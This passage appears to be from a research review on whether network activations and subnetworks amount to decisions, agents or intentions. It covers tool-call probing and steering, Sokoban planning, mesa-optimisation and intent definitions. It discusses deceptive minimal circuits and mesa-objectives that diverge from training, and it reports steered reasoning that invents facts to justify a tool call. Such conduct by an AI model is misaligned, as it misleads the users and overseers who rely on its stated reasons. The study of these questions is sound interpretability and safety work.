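Linear probes trained on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would later call a tool. Their accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "call" example than to a randomly chosen "no call" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC dipped early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe's prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

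These scores are high, but the study has no text-only baseline, and the prompts in both benchmarks probably contain many cues that a text-only probe could use. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all. In the BFCL set, requests that call for a tool come from one source and requests that don't come from another, so a probe could do well by recognising the source. The activation before reasoning may therefore represent the situation ("none of these tools fits") and not yet the choice.

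The test of control used steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the early activations of examples that led to a tool call (μ₊) and of those that didn't (μ₋), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state:

v = μ₊ − μ₋, h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes towards a call and a negative α away from one. For each direction they used 100 examples in which the model would otherwise have done the opposite. The abstract gives the share of flipped choices as 7–79%. At the strongest settings, the detailed results are:

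| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation size, did not flip any choices, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not only on disturbing the activations.

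It is less clear that steering changed a choice the model had already made. Adding v once moves the average "no call" state to the average "call" state. The strongest settings added it 12 times, or 30 times for GLM on BFCL, which probably took the state well outside its normal range along that direction. At the weakest settings, between 3% and 29% of choices flipped. The researchers also kept adding v while the model wrote its reasoning, so some of the steering may have worked by changing what the model wrote, which then changed the choice. Qwen3-4B was easier to flip with reasoning switched on than off (62% against 29% for induced calls on When2Call). If the choice had been fixed before the reasoning began, one would expect reasoning to make little difference.

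The written reasoning usually ended up supporting the new choice. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, then set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of Qwen's 62 induced calls on When2Call, and in 53 of those the reasoning invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call. When steering suppressed a call, Qwen more often hedged and re-examined the request at length until it concluded that it shouldn't make the call. In cases where steering flipped the choice, the reasoning was on average 5% to 102% longer, depending on the condition.

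This is good evidence that written reasoning can justify a choice that something else has pushed the model towards. The flips can't show whether this also happens without steering.

### A choice that becomes readable only at the end

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a very different pattern in Qwen3-8B. The model followed a conversation among several people and had to choose between speaking and staying silent. It was supposed to speak if, for instance, the group had accepted a wrong fact. Speaking was the correct choice at only about 13% of the moments in the dataset.

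Before the reasoning, a probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.664 (standard deviation 0.034). A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631 (standard deviation 0.053), so the activations added almost nothing. The probe's score was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, but it was 0.976 at the end.

Mendi and Bent took more precautions than most probing studies do. They chose the network layer without looking at the test data, and they compared only examples from the same family of conversations. In a mixed dataset, a probe can succeed by recognising where an example came from, which would have raised the early scores. But the trajectory rests on 196 examples and four positions within the reasoning, and it depends on the kind of text. Most of the probing used short reconstructed conversations, but on full conversations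 a modest early signal did exceed the text baseline.

The jump at the end may also come from text the model has just produced. By then it may have written something like "I should stay silent", which a probe could pick up. The baseline of 0.631 covers the words of the conversation but not those of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent give the same warning about probes for the model's stated reasons.

The activations did contain information about the kind of situation early on. A probe that chose among five reasons for speaking, such as a factual error or an undefined concept, scored 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 at the end. Chance is 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels reach about 0.29. So the model seems to represent the situation first and the choice later. This is the earlier distinction between an activation for the suitable belt and an activation for the command.

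Mendi and Bent altered the text of the reasoning but not the activations, and they describe their probe results as correlational. Cutting the reasoning short changed many choices, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from breaking the expected format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved choices back towards the original ones by a modest but statistically reliable amount, so the content of the reasoning had some influence.

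Mendi and Bent also changed the consequences of the choice, which no other language-model study discussed here did. In a single training run, the reward was 1 for a correct choice, 0 for an unnecessary interruption and −0.5 for a missed opportunity. The model missed 15.8% of its opportunities to speak, down from 57.9%, and interrupted at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23.2%. The policy adapted to the reward, but the result doesn't show where in the network the choice is made. They report no probes of this version of the model, and retraining a whole network makes nearly every activation count as a decision under Kenton and colleagues' test.

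### The eventual answer or the next word?

A model often names several candidates in its chain of thought before settling on one. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe that finds "Anna" at that point might be detecting the model's eventual answer or only the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and the other to predict its final answer. To separate these targets, they looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases in which it hadn't yet named the right one. The two targets always differ at that point.

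Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of artificial logic puzzles with several symmetrical candidates. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. (Chance is higher for the next mention because the right answer is never among the options.) The difference between the two improvements over chance is what Han and colleagues call the emission gap:

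(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.575. The answer could be read only at chance 16 tokens before the conclusion first named it, but 39% of the time four tokens before and 86% of the time one token before. A probe placed one token before the answer would seem to detect a decision, but it would mostly be detecting the next word.

A weak result for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too crude. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe recovered the answer 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 22.1% without the signal. Shuffled labels and randomly chosen positions gave results near chance, and the pattern held in every layer they tested from layer 20 upwards. These checks show that the probe can detect an answer stored in the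 same form as the added signal, but the network could store its answer in another form.

Han and colleagues also report the opposite result, for Qwen3-8B answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with its reasoning switched on. This time the probe could draw on all the preceding reasoning, and they applied it wherever the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probe now predicted the final answer better, beating that target's baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next mention. Even before the reasoning mentioned any option, it beat the final-answer baseline by 40 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so its predictions didn't simply reflect the correct answer to the question.

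Han and colleagues have weaker evidence on control. Their first attempt at steering changed no answers in 400 trials, even at the point where the model writes its answer, so they drew no conclusion from it. They then tried an interchange intervention on DecisionDepth, replacing the layer-20 state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The next name changed to the intended one in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. They call this experiment exploratory and note that a full state taken from just before a name would almost certainly control that name. Still, the activation before a mention is readable and controls the next word, but it appears to have very little effect on the answer.

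### Why the three studies disagree

| Model and task | Where the probe reads | How readable the eventual choice is |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, tool calls | before reasoning | AUROC above 0.90, no text baseline |
| Qwen3-8B, speak or stay silent | before reasoning | AUROC 0.664, text alone 0.631 |
| Qwen3-8B, speak or stay silent | end of reasoning | AUROC 0.976 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to choose without reasoning | just before the choice | AUROC 0.997, text alone 0.621 |
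| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | before it names a wrong candidate | 22.1% correct, chance 18.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | throughout the reasoning | 63 points above baseline |

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B produced both results. Its choice to speak was barely readable for most of the reasoning, while its answers to MMLU questions were readable before it had mentioned any option.

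Whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task probably matters more. On DecisionDepth, Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% of the puzzles right after writing out its reasoning, yet a probe at the prompt predicted its answer no better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B got 51.1% right with written reasoning and did no better than guessing without it. For such puzzles there may be no answer to read at the start. Similarly, Qwen3-8B without reasoning chose to speak at almost every opportunity, so it needed reasoning to tell the two kinds of moment apart. By contrast, many MMLU questions ask for facts that a model can recall at once, and a model can often tell whether a suitable tool exists by comparing the request with the list. This explanation fits all the rows, but nobody has tested it by varying only the difficulty of a single task.

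It also matters when the activations are read. At the end of the reasoning, or in a model that doesn't reason, the choice is the next thing the model writes, so the scores of 0.976 and 0.997 could be high for the reason that Han and colleagues identify. This objection doesn't apply to the early result for tool calls, because the model starts its reasoning next, but that result lacks a text baseline.

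Han and colleagues tried to separate the model's influence from the task's by running two models on both DecisionDepth and MMLU with the same procedure. The probes for the next mention failed to train reliably on DecisionDepth, so the comparison is incomplete. The researchers rightly do not treat this failure as evidence that the information is missing.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

Games make it easier to change the consequences of a choice, since the experimenter controls the rules and the board. Several groups have studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around walls onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

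*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the rules. The network keeps a grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers, and updates the grid three times before each move. For every square, the researchers used linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than equivalent probes given only the board. Joined together, the predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for a few steps at the start.

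To test whether the probe's vectors could control the network's choice of route, they built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

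| Plan edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The researchers had designed these simple levels for the purpose. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on a similar network, with 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. Editing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect on the box in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

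In the same study, information that was easy to read from activations gave little control over behavior. Probes for the player's own direction scored 72.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, but editing that direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. Probes for which box the player would move next scored 74.2, and edits worked in 5.5%. The 7.1% for the player's direction is far below the 90–99% that Bush and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from how the edits were made. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square at a time, whereas Bush and colleagues blocked a whole route and repeated the edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the unedited squares contradict the edited one. Once they stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

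The later study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces these plans to particular channels of the network's hidden state, with one set for each direction of push. Connections between the channels extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that stop a route from extending into them.

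In examples from Bush and colleagues, the network's internal plan changed when a wall appeared partway through a level and blocked the obvious route, or disappeared and opened a better one. A new wall changes what a push achieves, so the plan changed in response to changed consequences, as the adaptation test requires. However, as with notices in a prompt, a modeller could treat the wall as an ordinary input, and the rule from board to plan would then count as fixed.

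The other half of the test is whether the response stops when the choice has no effect. Bush and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but one of their experiments comes close. They removed the player from the board, so nothing could push the boxes, and the network still formed plans for moving them. They take this as a sign that its planning generalises. Under the adaptation test, it counts against calling the plan a decision, because the activations seem to represent how the level could be solved whether or not a player is present. But there are only a few examples, and the network had not encountered this situation in training, so habit could explain them. A better experiment would keep the player on the board, disconnect the controls during training, and then check whether the plans still respond to new walls.

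In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues did change the consequences and retrain the network. The network sometimes walks in circles early in a level, and its plan improves faster than usual while it does. They suspected that it was using the time to plan, so they trained versions that could wait on the spot for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the network waited instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. This adaptation makes sense only if the delay is useful. As with the retrained Qwen3-8B, the result concerns the whole system together with its training, and doesn't show which activations hold the choice.

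The evidence on chess is less direct. Erik Jenner and co-authors (2024) found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but, as Bush and colleagues note, did not investigate whether it plans more generally.

In a network trained on a maze game, activations meet the tests of readability and control but fail the test of adaptation. The player must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks on the way to a gem. Probes on the network's middle layers identify its current target more than 95% of the time, and adding one constant to every activation in a layer changes the target. In a maze with no locks, the network normally goes for the blue key first in 93% of runs, but with the right constant it goes for the green key first in 94%. Setting the activations for some regions to zero, which is within their normal range, makes the player avoid those regions. Without locks,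 the keys are useless and the player could go straight to the gem, but the network still mostly collects them in the order that training made necessary. The activations control where the player goes, but the rule that sets them has not adapted to the keys being useless.

### How far each result gets

| Candidate decision | Readability | Control | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, before reasoning (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | yes, but no text baseline | partly, with strong and continuous steering | not tested |
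| Speaking or staying silent (Mendi and Bent) | only at the end of reasoning | not tested on activations | behaviour only, after retraining |
| Next candidate named, DecisionDepth (Han and colleagues) | yes | yes for the next word, hardly at all for the answer | not tested |
| Final answer, MMLU (Han and colleagues) | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Box route in Sokoban (Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues) | yes | yes, in about half to four-fifths of cases | partly: follows changes in walls, but persists without a player |
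| Target in the key maze | yes | yes | no, when the locks are gone |

The tool-call experiment would be the easiest to extend to adaptation, because a prompt can describe what a call will do. The following proposed design, which is not a published study, applies the parcel sorter's two notices to tool calls. The researcher uses one request and one list of tools, and varies two sentences in the prompt. The first states either that the tool is reliable or that it returns wrong results. The second states either that the system will carry out the model's calls or that it will ignore them and run the tool itself every time. The researcher trains the probe on prompts with a reliable tool and working calls, then keeps it fixed.

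If the early activation represents a decision, the choice read from it should change from "call" to "no call" when the tool becomes unreliable, but only if the system carries out the model's calls. If the reading changes just as much when the system ignores the calls, the activation more likely represents whether the tool is reliable. Steering the activation within its normal range, and only before the reasoning begins, would then show whether the model's choice depends on it.

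## Can a subnetwork be an agent with a goal of its own?

If an activation is a decision, the part of the network that computes it might serve the same goal as the rest of the network or a different one. Kenton and colleagues tell agents apart by their utilities, and no two agents can share one. Their Algorithm 2 assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them, whichever way the edges point. Suppose one decision serves U₁ and U₂ and another serves U₂ and U₃. Both decisions and all three utilities then belong to one agent, because U₂ links them.

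This rule can split one agent or merge several. A person who makes two unrelated decisions for unrelated purposes counts as two agents. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, because no experiment could distinguish that person from two people who each make one decision. The rule can also merge opponents. In a chess example that is not in the paper, the model has one variable for the result and no separate utilities for the players. White and Black would both play differently if the winning condition changed, so both sets of moves have a terminal edge from the result, and Algorithm 2 counts the players as one agent. Decisions grouped into one agent therefore depend on a common outcome, but they may aim for opposite values of it.

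### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic system, whose number of agents depends on how detailed the graph is, also shows how utilities separate agents inside one learning program. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor acts once. The variables are:

- Q, the critic's list of estimated rewards, one for each action
- A, the actor's action
- S, the state that the action leads to
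- R, the reward in that state
- Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the chosen action, which is the actor's utility
- W = −(R − Y)², which is the critic's utility and is highest, at 0, when the estimate is exactly right

Q and A determine Y, A influences S, S determines R, and R and Y determine W. The graph has no arrow from Q to A, but the critic's rule influences the actor's rule, because an actor that has learned different estimates prefers a different action.

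This example, which is not in the paper, shows how the experiment distinguishes the actor from the critic. Suppose action 1 leads to a state worth 1, action 2 leads to a state worth 0, and the critic's estimates are (1, 0). The actor takes action 1, and the critic makes no error. The experimenter then swaps the states that the two actions lead to. If the critic's estimates stay at (1, 0), the actor still takes action 1, because Y is still 1. So S̃ has no direct influence on Ã. But the critic's estimate is wrong, and W is −1. If the actor keeps taking action 1, the critic does best to lower its estimate for that action to 0, so S̃ does influence Q̃. This influence disappears when the reward no longer depends on the state, so it is not terminal.

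The terminal edges run from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃. No chain connects the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, one with A and Y and the other with Q and W.

Whether the system is trying to influence the state and the reward depends on the graph used to model it. Under a standard test for a single agent, a variable is a possible means to the agent's utility if it lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to that utility. Paul Christiano questioned this kind of analysis in 2019, in private communication with Kenton and colleagues, because of an apparently reasonable graph in which the critic is the only agent and A is a chance node. In that graph, the only directed path from the critic's decision Q to its utility W runs through Y and bypasses the state S and the reward R, so the test implies that the system is not trying to influence either of them. The algorithms rule this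 graph out because the actor's rule adapts.

| Graph | Agents | Does the system try to influence S and R? |
|---|---|---|
| A as a chance node (mistaken) | critic | no |
| full graph | actor and critic | the one-agent test does not apply |
| coarse graph with fewer variables | one | yes |

For the full graph, Kenton and colleagues call for a new concept that captures the combined influence of A and Q. Testing each agent separately would not help, because S and R lie neither on the path from A to Y nor on the path from Q to W. The coarse graph gives the expected answer. If it keeps only A → S → R, for example, the rules for omitted variables classify A as a decision and R as a utility, with S on the path between them.

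Neither the actor's utility nor the critic's favours a high reward. Suppose actions 1 and 2 have their original rewards of 1 and 0, but the critic estimates them as −1 and 0. The actor then chooses action 2, and the critic gets its maximum utility because it correctly predicts the reward of 0. The pair pursues reward only if something, such as occasional random actions, also makes the critic accurate about actions the actor does not prefer. So a system can pursue a goal that none of its parts has, and searching for goals one part at a time could miss it.

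### What follows for parts of one network

The actor and the critic are components of a training system, not subnetworks discovered inside a trained policy, and engineers gave each its own objective. The parts of a single network usually share an objective, as the human and the robot do in Kenton and colleagues' assistance game.

In that game, the human and the robot each make two decisions, and all four affect a utility U that both want to be high. Only the human knows θ, which represents the human's preferences, so the robot has to infer it from the human's decisions. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph. But Ũ has a terminal edge to every decision rule, so Algorithm 2 merges the human and the robot into one agent. Giving the human an extra utility, such as avoiding effort, would not separate them, because U would still connect them.

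If engineers train a whole network on one loss, and the graph represents that loss as one utility, every subnetwork that training adapts for its effect on the loss has a terminal edge from that utility. The same rules therefore merge all these subnetworks into one agent, whether they detect edges in images, choose moves or suppress another subnetwork's output. Kenton and colleagues do not state this result. It comes from the grouping rule and is not evidence that the network has a single goal.

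Parts of a network with different losses may count as separate agents, but only if no shared part connects them. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied uses the same recurrent layers to compute its next action and its value estimate, a forecast of future reward. If both training objectives adjust a unit in those layers, the unit has a terminal edge from each of the two utilities, which places both utilities in one agent.

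### Subagents by definition

Some researchers avoid the problem by defining parts of a network as agents from the start. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the next token. Its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), a choice they base on the fact that language models train to maximise log-probability. The network combines its subagents by a weighted product:

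P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

A subagent benefits if its expected utility is at least as high under the combined distribution P as under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree cannot both benefit. For example, if two equally weighted subagents give the first outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the combined probability is 0.71. The second subagent's expected utility rises from −0.67 to −0.63, but the first's falls from −0.50 to −0.63. With three or more outcomes, there are groups in which every member gains.

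These results describe when a coalition of subagents would be stable, but they can't establish that a network contains such a coalition. Each utility comes from the subagent's own distribution, so it doesn't show what that part would do if its output had different consequences. The division into parts is also arbitrary, because the weighted product corresponds to adding contributions to each token's score, and a score of 3 could be 1 + 2 or 5 − 2.

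*Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "policy" in a similarly weak sense. It converts the state of each layer, or of a module within a layer, into token probabilities the same way the model converts its final state, and treats the result as an "internal policy". Any vector of the right size yields such a policy, whether or not the vector serves a goal.

### Could training produce an optimiser with a different goal?

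Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described how a network could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

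"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimiser as a whole network running an optimisation process, not a subsystem or subagent within it. Still, the definition requires an internal objective, so some part of the network has to represent that objective, and an experimenter could intervene on that part.

Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with the behavioural objective, which an observer infers from what the system does. A bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, to behave like a bottle cap, but no mesa-objective, because it does not search for anything. The log utilities of Lee and colleagues resemble the bottle cap's objective, since each utility is derived from what the part already does.

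The mesa-objective can differ from the loss because the two only have to agree on the training data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a program is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and training would reward both equally. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a program that had learned to reach red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

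They also explain why training might favour search at all. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total effort P to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on giving the network the ability to do an amount x of optimisation for itself, and it divides the rest among the N situations. The best x maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x

The network's own search counts in full in every situation, while effort spent on ready-made policies is divided by N. As an example that is not in the paper, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². The best x is then 1 when N is 2, 5 when N is 10, and 10 when N is 20, which uses up the entire budget. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also expect memory and a preference for short programs to make mesa-optimisers more likely, and a penalty on running time to make them less likely.

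### Minimal circuits

If time penalties discourage internal optimisers, perhaps the most efficient solution to a task never contains one. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals.

His intuition was that it could not. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, but a smaller circuit within the daemon's could assume the answer is yes and keep only the useful computation. He could not prove this. The concepts of a daemon and optimisation are unclear, and if the daemon's computation is thoroughly scrambled, no efficient procedure can extract the useful part.

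Evan Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His argument assumes that the most compact way to solve some set of tasks is to search for a good policy and then run it, and that this search finds a deceptive policy for one of them. The smallest circuit that solves all the tasks must then perform the same search, so it also behaves deceptively on that task.

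A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception and does not need the circuit to search, so it shows that two open problems are equivalent but solves neither. Another asked why the fastest program would search for a policy instead of having the right one built in, since a demand for speed should remove search along with every other unnecessary computation. Hubinger replied that a table of ready-made answers would grow too large for a varied enough set of tasks, such as finding the minimum of any convex function. The second commenter agreed about the table but still expected good heuristics to beat general search.

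Even if the question were settled, we would learn little about ordinary networks. Engineers fix a network's size before training, so gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest circuit. Christiano himself thought the question mattered mainly for the concepts it would help develop, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity.

### How strong is the evidence?

The definition of an optimiser remains a weak point. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define". The 2019 paper leaves open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal. Its definition of an optimiser also does not match Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. A network that has memorised good responses is not an optimiser, because it does not search, but together with its training process it counts as an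 agent. A network that plans by search but cannot learn that the world has changed is an optimiser but not an agent.

Behaviour alone may not resolve these cases. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theorem on the limits of detecting misaligned objectives from behaviour after training, and recommends observing more than inputs and outputs. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues find it unclear whether current methods for studying networks' internal mechanisms are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

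Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study of the Sokoban network provides the best recent evidence that training can produce something like internal search. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state store planned routes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

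The network also compares alternatives. Routes that run into obstacles shrink back, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels for box movements to make the network take a different action, and succeeded in 86.3% of cases. They found similar channels and connections in four other networks they trained separately.

This is close to search through possible plans, but a subnetwork needs more than that to have a goal of its own. Boxes, walls and targets shape the routes directly, and the strength of a route seems to serve as both its representation and its score. The editing experiments changed the plan but not the standard for choosing between plans. An experimenter would have to change that standard to find out what the planning part aims for.

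### An intervention that would reveal a separate utility

The actor in the actor-critic system follows the critic's estimates and does not respond to changes in the real reward while those estimates stay fixed. This suggests a test that looks for the same pattern in a network with fixed weights. The test is a proposal, not a published experiment. Let P be the plan the network chooses and V the score its internal scoring rule gives that plan.

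1. Reverse the scoring rule everywhere the network uses it. A network that searches by this score now chooses plans it used to reject, while one that has memorised its plans carries on as before.
2. Give every plan the same score, then raise or lower that score for all of them together. If P serves V, the plan should stay the same, because no choice can improve the score.
3. Restore the original scoring rule and hold it fixed. Tell the network that different outcomes now earn the reward. If P has no other route to the reward, it continues to follow the old score.

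The first two results would identify V as a utility for P, and the third would distinguish V from the external reward. The graph should include the chosen plan's score but not the scores of the rejected candidates. The rejected candidates' scores are part of how the network chooses, like the mouse's memory of the ice, so they belong to P's rule. The experimenter also should not retrain the network between steps, because the training loss would then adapt both P and the scoring rule and merge them into one agent again.

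A separate utility might still agree with the loss in every situation that matters. Suppose all fragile parcels came in red boxes during training, and the sorter then receives one in a blue box. If it sends the parcel to the wrong belt, it might be scoring plans by colour, or its goal might be to protect fragile parcels and it misclassified this one as sturdy. The experimenter could check whether an activation elsewhere in the network correctly represents the parcel as fragile, and whether that information reaches the scoring rule. If both are true and the score still follows colour, the error is more likely in the goal than in the belief.

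The Sokoban network would be a difficult first subject because it has no obvious separate scoring rule to reverse. An experimenter could instead edit the connections that start routes at targets so that they start routes at another kind of square. If the network then pushed boxes to those squares, its planning might be directed at whatever these connections mark, or the edit might only have made the network represent those squares as targets. The experimenter could test the second explanation by checking whether some other channels, which mainly represent where the targets are, still show the true locations.

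## When must internal and output verdicts of intent agree?

A verdict of intent is narrower than a finding about what a network or one of its parts aims for. It is a judgment about whether the system made its choice in order to bring about one particular outcome, such as a fragile parcel landing on belt 1. In the causal model, a decision node represents that choice. If H and A could each plausibly be that node, using one rather than the other might lead to the opposite verdict on the same outcome in the same network.

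### From an everyday test to an inequality

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) first test for intent by comparing the action an agent took with another it could have taken. The agent intended an outcome if the other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurance money were certain to arrive anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it. Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect intent would also cover side effects that are almost certain.

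The test applies to particular outcomes, not to whole variables. For example, a surgical robot might operate on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die even with it. The robot intends the patient's survival if the patient lives, but it does not intend the death if the patient dies, because a guarantee that the patient would die without surgery would give the robot no reason to withhold surgery.

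Two refinements deal with harder cases. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. The test then has to guarantee a set of outcomes together. Any set that passes would still pass if Alice's subscription to the charity's newsletter were added, so Ward and colleagues require that no smaller set passes. They treat chance in the same way. The test guarantees outcomes only in the smallest sufficient set of settings, where each setting assigns a value to everything random in the model. If a spy sends a signal to lure a submarine into a minefield, but the signal gets lost and the submarine sails there by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this outcome.

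In the formal definition, the agent follows a policy π, and π̂ is an alternative from a reference set of policies that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a smallest set Y, and the setting to a smallest set W, for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held at its values under π in the settings W]

The left side is the expected utility of the policy the agent follows. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when the outcomes in Y are what they would have been under π. Each variable in Y can have its own set of settings.

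In the parcel sorter, for example, the command copies S, the conveyor puts the parcel on the commanded belt 90% of the time, and the alternative is to send every parcel to belt 0.

| Setting | Probability | Belt if A copies S | Belt if A is always 0 | Utility if A copies S | Utility if A is always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sturdy, conveyor works | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sturdy, conveyor slips | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
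| fragile, conveyor works | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fragile, conveyor slips | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Copying earns 0.9 and the alternative earns 0.5. Guaranteeing belt 1 for fragile parcels when the conveyor works raises the alternative to 0.95, so the inequality holds and the sorter intends that outcome. Guaranteeing the belt in both fragile settings would also satisfy the inequality, at exactly 0.9, but the smaller set is enough. The sorter therefore doesn't intend a fragile parcel to slip onto belt 0, even though its command led to that.

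Ward and colleagues revised an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends to bring about the best of the outcomes possible under its policy. Their counterexample is a recommender system that earns reward while a user watches. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the most reward, but the recommender can't cause this. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the sleep but not the ordinary watching. Under the new one, it intends the watching but not the sleep. The new definition also ensures that an agent's decision is an actual cause of whatever the agent intends, at least in the agent's own model of the world.

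### What the graph can rule out

The causal graph alone can settle some verdicts of intent, without any numerical values. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. For example, Bob cannot intend to destroy Alice's car, because nothing he cares about depends on the car. They also prove that, for any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some choice of probabilities and policy. The same criterion identifies what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent would gain or lose from being able to control a variable through its decision. The definition of intent therefore covers means as well as ends. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

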